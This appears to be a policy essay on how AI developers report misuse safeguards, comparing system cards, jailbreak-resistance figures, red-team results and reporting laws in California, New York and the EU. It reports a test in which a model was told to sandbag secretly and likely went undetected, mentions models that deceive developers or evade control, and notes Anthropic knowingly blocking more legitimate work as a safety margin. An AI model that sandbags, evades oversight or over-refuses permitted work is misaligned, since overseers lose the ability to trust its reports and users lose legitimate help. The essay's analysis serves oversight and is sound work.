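Publishing reports would only partly fix this market. A customer who reads that one model is easier to misuse than another gains little by paying more for the safer one, and may prefer the model that refuses less. Reports also have to reach readers who have a reason to care about the victims.

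### Who could act on a report

After reading a report, a regulator could order a repair, another developer could check whether the same attack works on its own model, and a legislator could learn that the law is too weak. Regulators need expertise as well as authority. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators currently have little expertise, and they urge governments to develop the ability to judge whether a developer's measures are adequate, along with the power to correct them.

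In the United States, much of that power does not yet exist at the federal level. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview from November 2026, reports that the administration has largely favoured voluntary safeguards and that proposals in Congress for mandatory audits and incident reports have not become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills under discussion in early December, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

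Blocking a model is a drastic response to most weaknesses in safeguards. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft would let the department ask a judge to halt a model only over a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. If a developer reported that its monitoring caught 60 percent of planted attacks while a rival's caught 90 percent, that would be worth knowing, but it probably wouldn't persuade a judge that disaster was near. A regulator would also need milder powers, such as ordering the developer to fix the safeguard and test it again. Anderljung and colleagues also suggest publicly naming companies that break the rules, as financial regulators do.

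Ball and Ramakrishnan defend a more modest purpose, arguing that the main task of regulation, at least for now, may be to reduce uncertainty about the risks. On this view, a report is useful even when nobody can yet act on the weakness it describes, because it helps lawmakers decide whether to create the power to act. This claim is easier to defend than the fourth premise, but reports that serve only this purpose give less protection in the meantime.

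### Objections and replies

Published reports can help attackers. A developer that reports catching 98 percent of harmful requests in English but 70 percent in Swahili tells attackers which language to use. It can avoid this by writing a public version with overall results and a confidential one with the methods and failures. Anderljung and colleagues recommend that governments collect only the confidential material they clearly need, limit how long they keep it and show it to few staff. This answers most of the objection, although attackers would have reason to steal a government archive of working jailbreaks, and a developer could cite security to hide results that are merely embarrassing.

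Delaying publication of a flaw helps less with AI models than with ordinary software. Researchers who find a software flaw often publish it a set number of days after reporting it to the company, which gives the company a reason to fix it quickly. Schuett and colleagues point out that it is often unclear how to fix a flaw in an AI model, so publishing it could be harmful.

A duty to report weaknesses may also discourage developers from looking for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this problem about laws that would apply only to models with dangerous properties, since a developer could avoid such a law by not testing for those properties. Requiring reports on safeguards creates a similar incentive. Suppose two products each have 20 serious weaknesses. One developer hires an excellent red team and reports 15 of them, while the other hires a poor one and reports two. Readers will probably think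 the second product is safer, which gives both developers a reason to hire poor red teams.

One reply is to require the tests as well as their results. Developers would then have to report who attacked the safeguards in the tests, for how long, with what access, and what they found. Because developers could still run the tests half-heartedly, the rule would also have to set a minimum effort or have outsiders run them. Ball and Ramakrishnan's own solution is to apply the law to companies based on their spending, so that nothing a company discovers can bring it under the law.

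Reporting may also become a formality. A compliance department can describe safeguards for 80 pages without including any result that could have been bad. Anderljung and colleagues mention the annual and quarterly reports that American companies file under a 1934 securities law as a model for AI reporting, but they also cite work on the shortcomings of mandatory disclosure. It would help to ask for a few results that could embarrass the developer, such as the share of planted attacks it catches, and to employ officials who question the answers, though the officials would be the main expense.

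Compliance costs burden small firms most. Anderljung and colleagues accept that regulation can strengthen established companies and suggest subsidies for smaller ones. Lawmakers more often propose scaling the duties to the developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would do this. Anthropic's draft follows the company's June framework, which would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. These thresholds would exempt Anthropic's small rivals, which counts against the suspicion that the company is trying to burden its competitors. Anthropic may gain more from another part of the draft, which would override some state laws.

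Exempting small firms is hard to reconcile with the premise about the weakest model, because a developer's revenue doesn't matter to an attacker. A reasonable compromise would be to require a short report from every developer whose model is capable enough to pose a risk. FAR.AI's low query costs suggest that some of the testing is cheap, although labour and tools would add to the cost.

Finally, rules may freeze practices that change from month to month. Schuett and colleagues give the example of training models to refuse harmful requests. Developers relied for years on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Later research suggested that changing how a model internally represents harmful behaviour might work better. A law that prescribed the older method would have discouraged developers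 from switching.

For this reason Schuett and colleagues favor specific rules for reporting but broad ones for preventing misuse. They think governments can already write specific reporting requirements, because governments know roughly what information they need and companies already publish documents of this kind. Specific wording also leaves less room for a company to withhold information to protect its trade secrets. To prevent misuse, a standards body might require a certain level of resistance to jailbreaks and let developers decide how to reach it.

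Schuett and colleagues list several assumptions that this division depends on, including that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that leading developers can cope with legal uncertainty. The second assumption is less plausible for a small developer, which may prefer a plain list of what to do. Even a specific reporting rule needs regular revision, because new attack methods make old tests outdated.

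### Models, uses or companies

Lawmakers who want reports also have to decide whom the law should cover. Rules on uses of AI place duties on whoever applies it in a particular setting, such as hiring or lending. Supporters of these rules argue that they leave developers free to experiment. But terrorists who use AI won't comply with a requirement to assess its impact. Anderljung and colleagues observe that criminals and terrorists are harder to regulate than companies in established industries, which is one of their reasons for placing duties on developers.

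Ball and Ramakrishnan add that rules on uses can be more burdensome than the alternatives. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill from 2025 that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems with a material effect on people's access to jobs and services. They argue that a small business might have had to write both documents just to advertise a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees it.

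Rules on AI models usually start from training compute. Anderljung and colleagues suggest it as an initial way to find the models that need attention, though they say their definition is not precise enough for a law. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, set its threshold at 10^26 operations. Schuett and colleagues accept that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. They would use a threshold as a first filter, then a risk assessment to determine any further duties.

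Ball and Ramakrishnan think compute is becoming a poor way to decide which models a law should cover. In the month of the veto, OpenAI introduced o1 and the much smaller o1-mini, which reason at length before answering. The smaller model almost certainly fell below the bill's compute threshold, yet it could outperform many frontier models at coding. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count compute used to generate training data or in failed training runs, and a developer could arrange its work to stay just under the limit.

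Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies. Their sample text covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development. Such a developer would report at regular intervals, and also whenever it made a decision likely to increase capabilities substantially or add a substantial risk of severe harm. This approach suits reports on safeguards well, because a developer can loosen a classifier or an account check without releasing a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a procedural failure can quickly make a safe product risky. A company might try to avoid the rule by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and banking regulators already have ways of treating related firms as one.

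A proposal from Representative Pramila Jayapal goes much further. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that AI companies would need a public charter to operate, and that their executives would sign quarterly safety certifications under penalty of perjury. Her framework doesn't define "AI company", so regulating companies doesn't remove the problem of definition.

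The more serious objection is that dangerous models may come from companies behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that rules for the largest developers may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and say they have no very good answer. They present this as a future problem, but for misuse by non-state actors it is already pressing, at least in cybersecurity, where the best open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones.

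A mixed rule, based on the size of the model and of the company, seems best for reports on safeguards. The company would file the report, which would cover all its products, however it divided them into models. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider mixed triggers worth exploring, and Anthropic's draft framework appears to use one, but the number of developers covered depends heavily on how lawmakers combine the conditions. Anthropic's framework applies only to large companies with very large models. A law that applied when either condition was met would reach more of the developers an attacker might choose, but it would also burden more small firms.

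### Voluntary and mandatory reports

A voluntary report may be franker than a compulsory one. The developer doesn't have to show that the report is complete, so it can describe a failure it only half understands because other researchers might find it useful. When the law requires a report and punishes false statements, lawyers will go over every sentence and tend to favour the vaguest wording the law allows. But a developer reporting voluntarily also chooses what to cover, so it can be candid about a jailbreak it has fixed and leave out one it can't fix.

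The biggest weakness of voluntary reporting is incomplete coverage, because the developers with the weakest safeguards have the least reason to take part. If readers assumed the worst about any company that published nothing, every developer except the very weakest would gain by publishing. But readers can't easily check what a developer publishes, many customers don't care, and a company may have innocent reasons for silence, such as a small staff.

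The few known cases fit this pattern. xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the New York Times about Boko Haram's use of their models, and Z.ai had published no results on the safeguards of GLM-5.2. A company's silence doesn't prove that its safeguards are weak, though xAI's model did come last in FAR.AI's comparison. A legal duty to report would reach reluctant developers within a government's jurisdiction, but it would have much less effect on a foreign company whose model weights anyone can download.

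Developers that report voluntarily choose their own tests and their own definition of a successful attack, which makes their results hard to compare. A government can require common measures, but several governments may require different ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that American states with similar compute thresholds could count compute differently, so that a model could fall under the law in one state but not in another. The states' requirements already differ. Tam reports that California requires safety frameworks and incident reports, while Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028. Companies could agree on a common test without a law, but a developer that expected to fail it would have good reason not to take part.

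The case for mandatory reporting is therefore that it would bring in more developers, and there is less reason to think it would make them candid. This supports requiring developers to disclose the state of their safeguards to someone outside the company, but it leaves open who that should be. A confidential report to a capable regulator would cover much of what developers now keep to themselves without giving attackers any information, but customers and other developers couldn't use it. The right level of detail depends on who the readers are and what they can do about a weakness. A reporting requirement would also have to set how often developers report. An annual report could be out of date within weeks, since developers release new models every few months, while a monthly one might occupy the staff who would otherwise be fixing the weaknesses.

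## Voluntary reports and their record

Developers published reports on their safeguards before any law required them to. California has since required safety frameworks, but developers still decide most of what they disclose about a particular model.

### Promises, questionnaires and threat reports

The broadest promise is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and which safeguards those capabilities trigger. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and each company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below them. The signatories also promised to be open about how they carried this out, unless openness would increase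 risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. That exception is reasonable, but each company decides for itself when it applies.

Companies that signed have not always reported much. Z.ai signed under its earlier name, Zhipu, and two years later had published no results on GLM-5.2's safeguards. DeepSeek was not one of the sixteen signatories.

Companies also publish threat reports, which describe accounts they have caught and banned. Anthropic has published one on the state-backed hackers it called GTG-1002, and another, in August 2025, on a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. These reports are valuable because they show how attackers got past safeguards in practice. But they cover only the cases that a company noticed and chose to publish. The public learned about Boko Haram's AI units, for example,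 from a researcher rather than from a company.

Some reporting stays within the industry. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Members can therefore warn each other of a jailbreak without publishing the method, but outsiders can't tell how often they do or whether they act on the warnings.

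The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a reporting framework for the Hiroshima process, the G7's voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI. Companies answer a common set of questions in their own words, and the OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organisations took part in the first round in spring 2025. Common questions make it easier to notice when a company has avoided one. But the framework also covers subjects such as governance and content labelling, and it mostly asks companies to describe their practices. It is better suited to showing that a safeguard exists than how well it works.

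### OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra

System cards contain most of the published measurements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, covers the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. OpenAI treats Astra as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model might meaningfully help novices create known threats.

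The card describes the safeguards in some detail. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse harmful requests and can make the refusals stricter for accounts it considers risky. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and passes relevant ones to a slower model that reasons about the content and can block the answer. In higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity while it writes. If the activity looks dangerous, the system pauses the answer until a separate check finishes. OpenAI says it trains the biology refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests.

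Some of the results, with those of the previous model, are as follows.

| Test | Who ran it | Tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe biology requests handled safely | OpenAI | Model alone | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use biology requests handled safely | OpenAI | Model alone | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless biology requests not refused | OpenAI | Model alone | 98.9% | 97.8% |
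| Severe biology jailbreaks resisted | OpenAI | Model alone | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Cyber jailbreaks resisted | OpenAI | Model alone | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Harmful biology requests refused | SecureBio | Model with safeguards | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless biology requests allowed | SecureBio | Model with safeguards | 99% | 95.3% |

SecureBio's figures deserve the most attention. Astra answered about one in six of the requests that SecureBio wanted it to refuse, whereas OpenAI's own test of severe requests implies a failure rate of about one in 500. The two tests used different requests, and SecureBio noted when testing GPT-5.6 Sol that the answers a model gives instead of refusing vary widely in risk. Many of Astra's answers may therefore have been of little use to an attacker. Even so, an outside organisation that chose its own questions got a much less flattering result, and OpenAI deserves credit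 for publishing it.

The improvement in the jailbreak results looks enormous partly because of how OpenAI built the test. Attacking programs wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to score badly. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which makes the result more convincing. But the prompts are a fixed set, while a real attacker keeps trying. If Astra resisted each cyber jailbreak with an independent probability of 91.5 percent, it would resist ten in a row only about 41 percent of the time. OpenAI ran a separate test in which the attackers adapt to the model's answers and the model succeeds only if it withstands every attempt. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on earlier models in that test.

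GPT-5.6 Sol's weak scores also show why it matters which safeguard layers a test includes. FAR.AI's researchers found no universal jailbreak in the same model in July. They used different attacks and tested the public product, so the results are only loosely comparable, but Sol's classifiers were probably stopping much of what its refusals missed.

OpenAI also attacked Astra with the safeguards switched on. One part of its automated search used about 200,000 A100 hours, equivalent to running one of these common AI chips for nearly 23 years. The search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. OpenAI says it has added mitigations and is still testing them against new attacks, but it doesn't say how many jailbreaks it found.

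Four private red-teaming organisations, which the card doesn't name, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. They had unusually good access and could see which layer had blocked an attempt. To qualify, a jailbreak had to get answers that OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI then checked how much of the model's ability survived the jailbreak. This sensibly excludes tricks that produce useless answers. But without the number of attempts or hours spent, readers can't put an upper bound on the success rate.

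In the section on account enforcement, OpenAI lists what it may do to a suspicious account, from extra monitoring to a ban. It does not report how many accounts it has restricted or banned, or how quickly it acts. OpenAI says that it relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans" to slow down biological attackers, because it expects them to need repeated help with problems at several stages. The speed of bans is therefore important to its argument, and knowing the time between a first dangerous request and a ban would help outsiders judge how much an attacker could learn in between.

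The trusted-access figures are more complete. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's scheme for vetted cyber defenders, Astra completes 92 percent of exploit-creation tasks, up from 2.4 percent, and 76.9 percent of simulated attacks for defensive testing, up from 7.4 percent. Astra still fully completes only 3.5 percent of a broader set of advanced cyber requests. These figures indicate how much an attacker could gain from a stolen account. Individual members must turn on stronger account security before they can use Daybreak Blue, but OpenAI doesn't report how many people or organisations have access, or how often its vetting has rejected an impostor.

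On 22 September OpenAI added results for two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It treats both as High in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity. Without the other safeguard layers, Sol resisted 81.3 percent of the severe biology jailbreaks and Luna resisted 73.0 percent, well below Astra's 98.2 percent. Covering all three models makes the card more useful, because someone planning a poisoning could use a cheaper model if it were capable enough.

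Better refusals also make tests of dangerous capability harder to interpret. Astra scored 63.3 percent on a multiple-choice test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, below the expert baseline of 80 percent, but it refused many of the questions. The score rose to 90 percent when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, and OpenAI uses that figure as a cautious upper bound. A less careful developer could present the lower score as evidence that its model knew little.

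The card summarises a longer internal Safeguards Report, which OpenAI's leadership used to decide that the safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI says it left out details that might help attackers, and it disclosed the pathogens and attackers in its three biological scenarios only to selected outsiders. Much of this secrecy is justified, but it means the public sees the claim of acceptable risk without the full argument for it. The card also doesn't give a numerical limit on risk that a critic could compare with the results.

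### Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. Anthropic concludes that the model has "CB-1" capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which concern new ones. It therefore gave the model the same biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It says the cyber safeguards enforce the same policy as those on Claude Opus 5 and are about as robust as those on Fable 5.1. It also reports finding no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak.

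Most of these claims about coverage and resistance compare one Anthropic model with another. To judge how strong the safeguards are, a reader has to look up the earlier models and Anthropic's definition of a critical jailbreak. FAR.AI's test found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5, which provides some outside support. That result is only indirect evidence about Opus 5.5, whose trained refusals may be weaker or stronger even where the classifiers are the same.

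Anthropic reports unfavourable results. In simulated programming and computer-use work, without the extra safeguards in the customer product, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often of the models tested and helped with legitimate and dual-use security work most often. In long conversations, it had improved at handling requests about biological weapons but become worse at handling those about surveillance and influence operations. The refusal result shows how much the product depends on the extra safeguards. One of these safeguards sends most cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Verified security professionals and biologists can apply for fewer restrictions.

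Anthropic says in the card that it has temporarily set a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works on reducing false positives. It therefore accepts blocking more legitimate work for now. The safeguards will presumably change after the card's publication.

Anthropic has already changed its safeguards between cards. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent in August to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 conversations, 20 of them dangerous. An 85 percent cut leaves 150 blocks, which could include all 20 dangerous conversations or none. The reduction helps biologists, but Anthropic would need to measure recall separately to show that it didn't also help attackers.

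A similar figure in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* needs the same caution. Anthropic says its newest cyber safeguards produce 60 percent fewer false positives, partly because customers may now use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. Some of the improvement therefore comes from a more permissive rule rather than a more accurate classifier. Anthropic was open about this, but the 60 percent figure would mislead if quoted without that explanation.

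According to the same announcement, Anthropic is developing a system that stores data in cloud infrastructure controlled by the customer. Until it is ready, eligible business customers can use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. Filters can still act during a conversation, but if Anthropic keeps no records, it will have trouble finding an attack that becomes recognisable only over several weeks. A good coverage claim would include the share of traffic under such arrangements.

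Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the organisations that tested the model before release. Their involvement supports a claim about misuse safeguards only if they tested those safeguards.

The two companies' cards are hard to compare, and readers disagree about how much detail is enough. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi called OpenAI's card for that earlier model "stingy" beside Anthropic's much longer ones. But length isn't a very good measure, since SecureBio's four percentages are more useful than many pages of description. They would be more useful still if SecureBio ran the same test on Opus 5.5 and both companies published the results.

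### Independent comparisons

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares AI companies' published safety policies. The March 2025 edition lists twelve companies with such a policy. The common elements include capability thresholds, protection of model weights, safeguards on deployed models, and conditions for halting deployment or development. The comparison can show which promises a company has left out, but it doesn't test whether companies keep their promises. Two policies can also both include "deployment safeguards" while requiring very different things.

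The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts judged eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, using public documents and companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek received a D, and Alibaba Cloud a D−.

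An overall grade is a poor guide to misuse safeguards because it also covers governance and plans for controlling much more advanced AI. Google DeepMind's C is close to the leaders' C+, but seven months later its model did far worse than the leaders' models in FAR.AI's test. The index also depends partly on disclosure, so a company can raise its grade by publishing more without making its product harder to misuse. This gives companies a useful incentive to disclose, provided nobody treats the grade as a measure of security.

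### Reports to the US government

A company can give a government more information and access than it gives the public. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 dealt with voluntary government access to models before release, but the testing framework meant to accompany it was still unpublished in September. Without it, companies that offer access have no common standard for what officials should test, how long officials should have, or what companies should tell them about safeguards.

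According to the Astra card, UK AISI tested before release how well people could monitor the model's reasoning. Such monitoring matters more for keeping the model under control than for stopping terrorists. UK AISI ran out of time to test how the model carries out long tasks on its own, and said the short testing period had limited the depth of its analysis. A developer's choice of release date limits how much an outside tester can find out, so a government relying on voluntary access should at least agree a minimum testing period in advance.

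On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. An external auditor could in principle check the claims in a system card. Whether the accord improves reports on misuse will depend on whether the auditors test safeguards and whether anyone outside the company sees the findings. xAI, which came last in FAR.AI's test, signed the accord, but no Chinese developer did.

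### When the promises change

Anthropic publishes more about its risks than most companies. One of its earlier risk reports lists real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls and a bug bounty (payments to outsiders who find flaws) among its safeguards against known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic has changed the policy behind these reports several times.

Anthropic made its largest change in February 2026, with version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor reported that Anthropic wanted to avoid slowing its development. There is a serious argument for this exception. If a careful company stops and the others carry on, it loses customers and influence,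 and the most capable models come from companies with weaker safeguards. FAR.AI's results make that worry plausible.

The argument is awkward because a promise to pause always mattered most in a close race, when a developer would lose the most by pausing. The Seoul commitments contain no exception for competitors. Version 3.0 added regular risk reports and safety roadmaps, which give outsiders more information about the risks, but it weakened Anthropic's promise about what it will do if those risks are too high.

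A smaller revision shows how a change in wording can affect a reported result. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons from whether a model could significantly help attackers to whether it could replace the scarce expertise of world-leading specialists. He argues that the new threshold is strictly harder to meet and assumes such expertise is the only obstacle that counts. He also objects that Anthropic called the change a "clarification" in the system card, when the policy correctly called it a revision.

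His criticism bears directly on the September card. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 doesn't reach CB-2 because its weaknesses limit how well it can substitute for scarce human expertise, which is the wording of the revised test. The conclusion may well be right under both versions, but a reader comparing it with results from before the change needs to know that the threshold changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on the updated threshold and on how the company handles redactions. Disclosing the change is better than making it silently. Ideally, Anthropic would also report, for at least one model after each change, whether it would have crossed the old threshold.

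OpenAI's change log for the Astra card is a useful precedent for corrections. It lists each update by date and records errors, such as wrong scores on a medical benchmark caused by a misconfigured test. The card also reports that OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform secretly on tests and found that it probably could not reliably catch the model if it did this without instruction. Such unflattering disclosures count against the view that voluntary reports are merely advertising.

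Developers choose which subjects to be candid about. Before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that, based on retrospective tests, its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. This matters because it implies that customers had better protection than OpenAI's own evaluators did. Before believing it, a sceptic would want to know how many times OpenAI replayed the attack and how often the safeguards stopped it, but OpenAI doesn't have to provide those numbers in a voluntary report.

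## Reporting duties in law

California, the European Union and China already require some AI developers to report on their models, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. These laws set the following duties on safeguards against outside misuse, meaning misuse by customers or anyone else outside the company.

| Law | What the developer must report | To whom | When | Maximum penalty |
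|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | How it applies safeguards and has outsiders assess them; summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk; misuse that has caused catastrophic harm | The public; incidents go to the state's Office of Emergency Services | By a model's release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | The public; incidents go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | By a model's release; incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if life is in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
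| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California, plus an independent audit of compliance | The public; incidents go to the state's emergency agency and attorney general | As in New York; framework and yearly audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU, AI Act with its Code of Practice | Each safeguard, how it meets the Code's requirements, and its limitations | The Commission's AI Office; the public may get a summary | By a model's release, with updates; incidents within 2 to 15 days | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
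| China, Interim Measures on generative AI | A security assessment, mostly about content; illegal use by customers | Regulators | Assessment before launch; illegal use when discovered | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws |

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. The subjects most relevant to misuse are how it applies mitigations, reviews their adequacy before release, and uses third parties to assess their effectiveness. The developer must review the framework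 every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. The law sets no minimum standard for the mitigations and doesn't require developers to give any figure for how well the mitigations work.

The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A smaller frontier developer need only give basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large one must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card is enough if it contains this information. OpenAI could probably have complied without including most of the measurements in its card for GPT-6 Astra, including SecureBio's unflattering refusal rates.

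Releases to a limited group also require a report, unless their main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so a developer can't avoid reporting by selling a model only to vetted customers. The law is weaker on changes to safeguards between releases. In August, for instance, Anthropic reduced the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5, which was already public. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it decides when a modified model needs a new report, so whether a looser filter requires one depends largely on what the developer wrote there.

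The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes much misuse. It covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

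SB 53's reporting requirement covers a novice who gets help making a biological virus, but not a terrorist who gets help with ordinary explosives, however many people the bomb kills. The law therefore doesn't require a report on the safeguards that Boko Haram's trained users got past. The words "no meaningful human oversight" also exclude a hacker who supervises the model closely, even if the attack causes billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily report a wider range of cyber misuse.

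The definition also excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a textbook or any other source that isn't a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A developer can't use this exclusion just because a rival's chatbot or an open-weight model would have given the same answer.

### What California officials learn about misuse

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Misuse by outsiders qualifies when a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The definition also covers death or injury resulting from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, and certain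 cases in which a model deceives its developer.

Both deadlines apply only once an event meets this definition. Suppose a developer's monitoring team discovers a graduate student has spent three weeks getting help with a dangerous pathogen. The company bans him and calls the police, who arrest him before he has made anything. SB 53 doesn't appear to require an incident report, because no harm has occurred. It also doesn't require one when a researcher finds a universal jailbreak for biology. Officials could learn a great deal from such near misses about weak safeguards while there is still time to fix them, but developers don't have to disclose them.

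Large developers also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of certain risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The summaries cover only catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models, for example a model that circumvents oversight while doing research for the company. They do not cover terrorists' use of the public product, so they are not a confidential channel for details of safeguards against such use that would be dangerous to publish.

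According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an amendment to SB 53 removed assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements and replaced them with confidential summaries. Assessments of outside misuse stayed in the public documents, with no confidential version. Officials therefore get their routine information about safeguards against such misuse from the same documents as the public. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years, but they have no routine duty to show it to the state.

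### Penalties and their side effects

According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, a large developer may have to pay up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a prohibited false statement or failing to follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. An earlier version allowed $10 million, according to the legislative analysis. For a company that only just counts as large, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, and publicity from a lawsuit would probably do more harm. The penalty section doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, though they too must publish basic reports, report incidents and avoid false statements.

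The rule against false statements may be the most useful part of the law for misuse safeguards. It covers any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, unless the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. The rule is not limited to documents that the law requires, so a company could face a penalty for writing in a voluntary blog post that testers had found no universal biological jailbreak when it knew they had found three.

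The penalty for breaking a framework may also encourage developers to make vaguer promises. Suppose one developer promises to catch 95 percent of planted biological attacks, another promises "proportionate mitigations", and both catch 80 percent. The first has clearly broken its framework, while the second can argue that 80 percent was proportionate. The duty to publish and justify changes limits this somewhat, since a developer that deletes a specific promise has to explain why, but it does nothing about promises that were vague from the start.

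### New York

New York passed the RAISE Act in 2025 and then largely rewrote it to resemble California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports, but the wording differs slightly. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, whereas California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. New York officials would therefore have a somewhat better argument for requiring more than a few general sentences about safeguards.

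Developers in New York have 72 hours to report an incident. The period starts when they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe it has, so they can't delay the report by prolonging an investigation. But New York uses California's definition of an incident, so the foiled plot would again go unreported. The quarterly summaries again cover only internal use.

New York's most promising addition is a power to make rules. A new office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will administer the law. It may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would facilitate safety and transparency. This could allow it to require large developers to report the share of planted attacks they catch, or how long they take to fix a known jailbreak, without waiting for the legislature. Large developers will share the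 office's costs, which should make it easier to hire staff who know what information to request.

Each large developer must also file a disclosure statement naming its owners and contact people, and renew it every two years. A company that doesn't file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The statement would give officials investigating an attack someone to contact at the company, but it contains no information about safeguards.

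### Illinois

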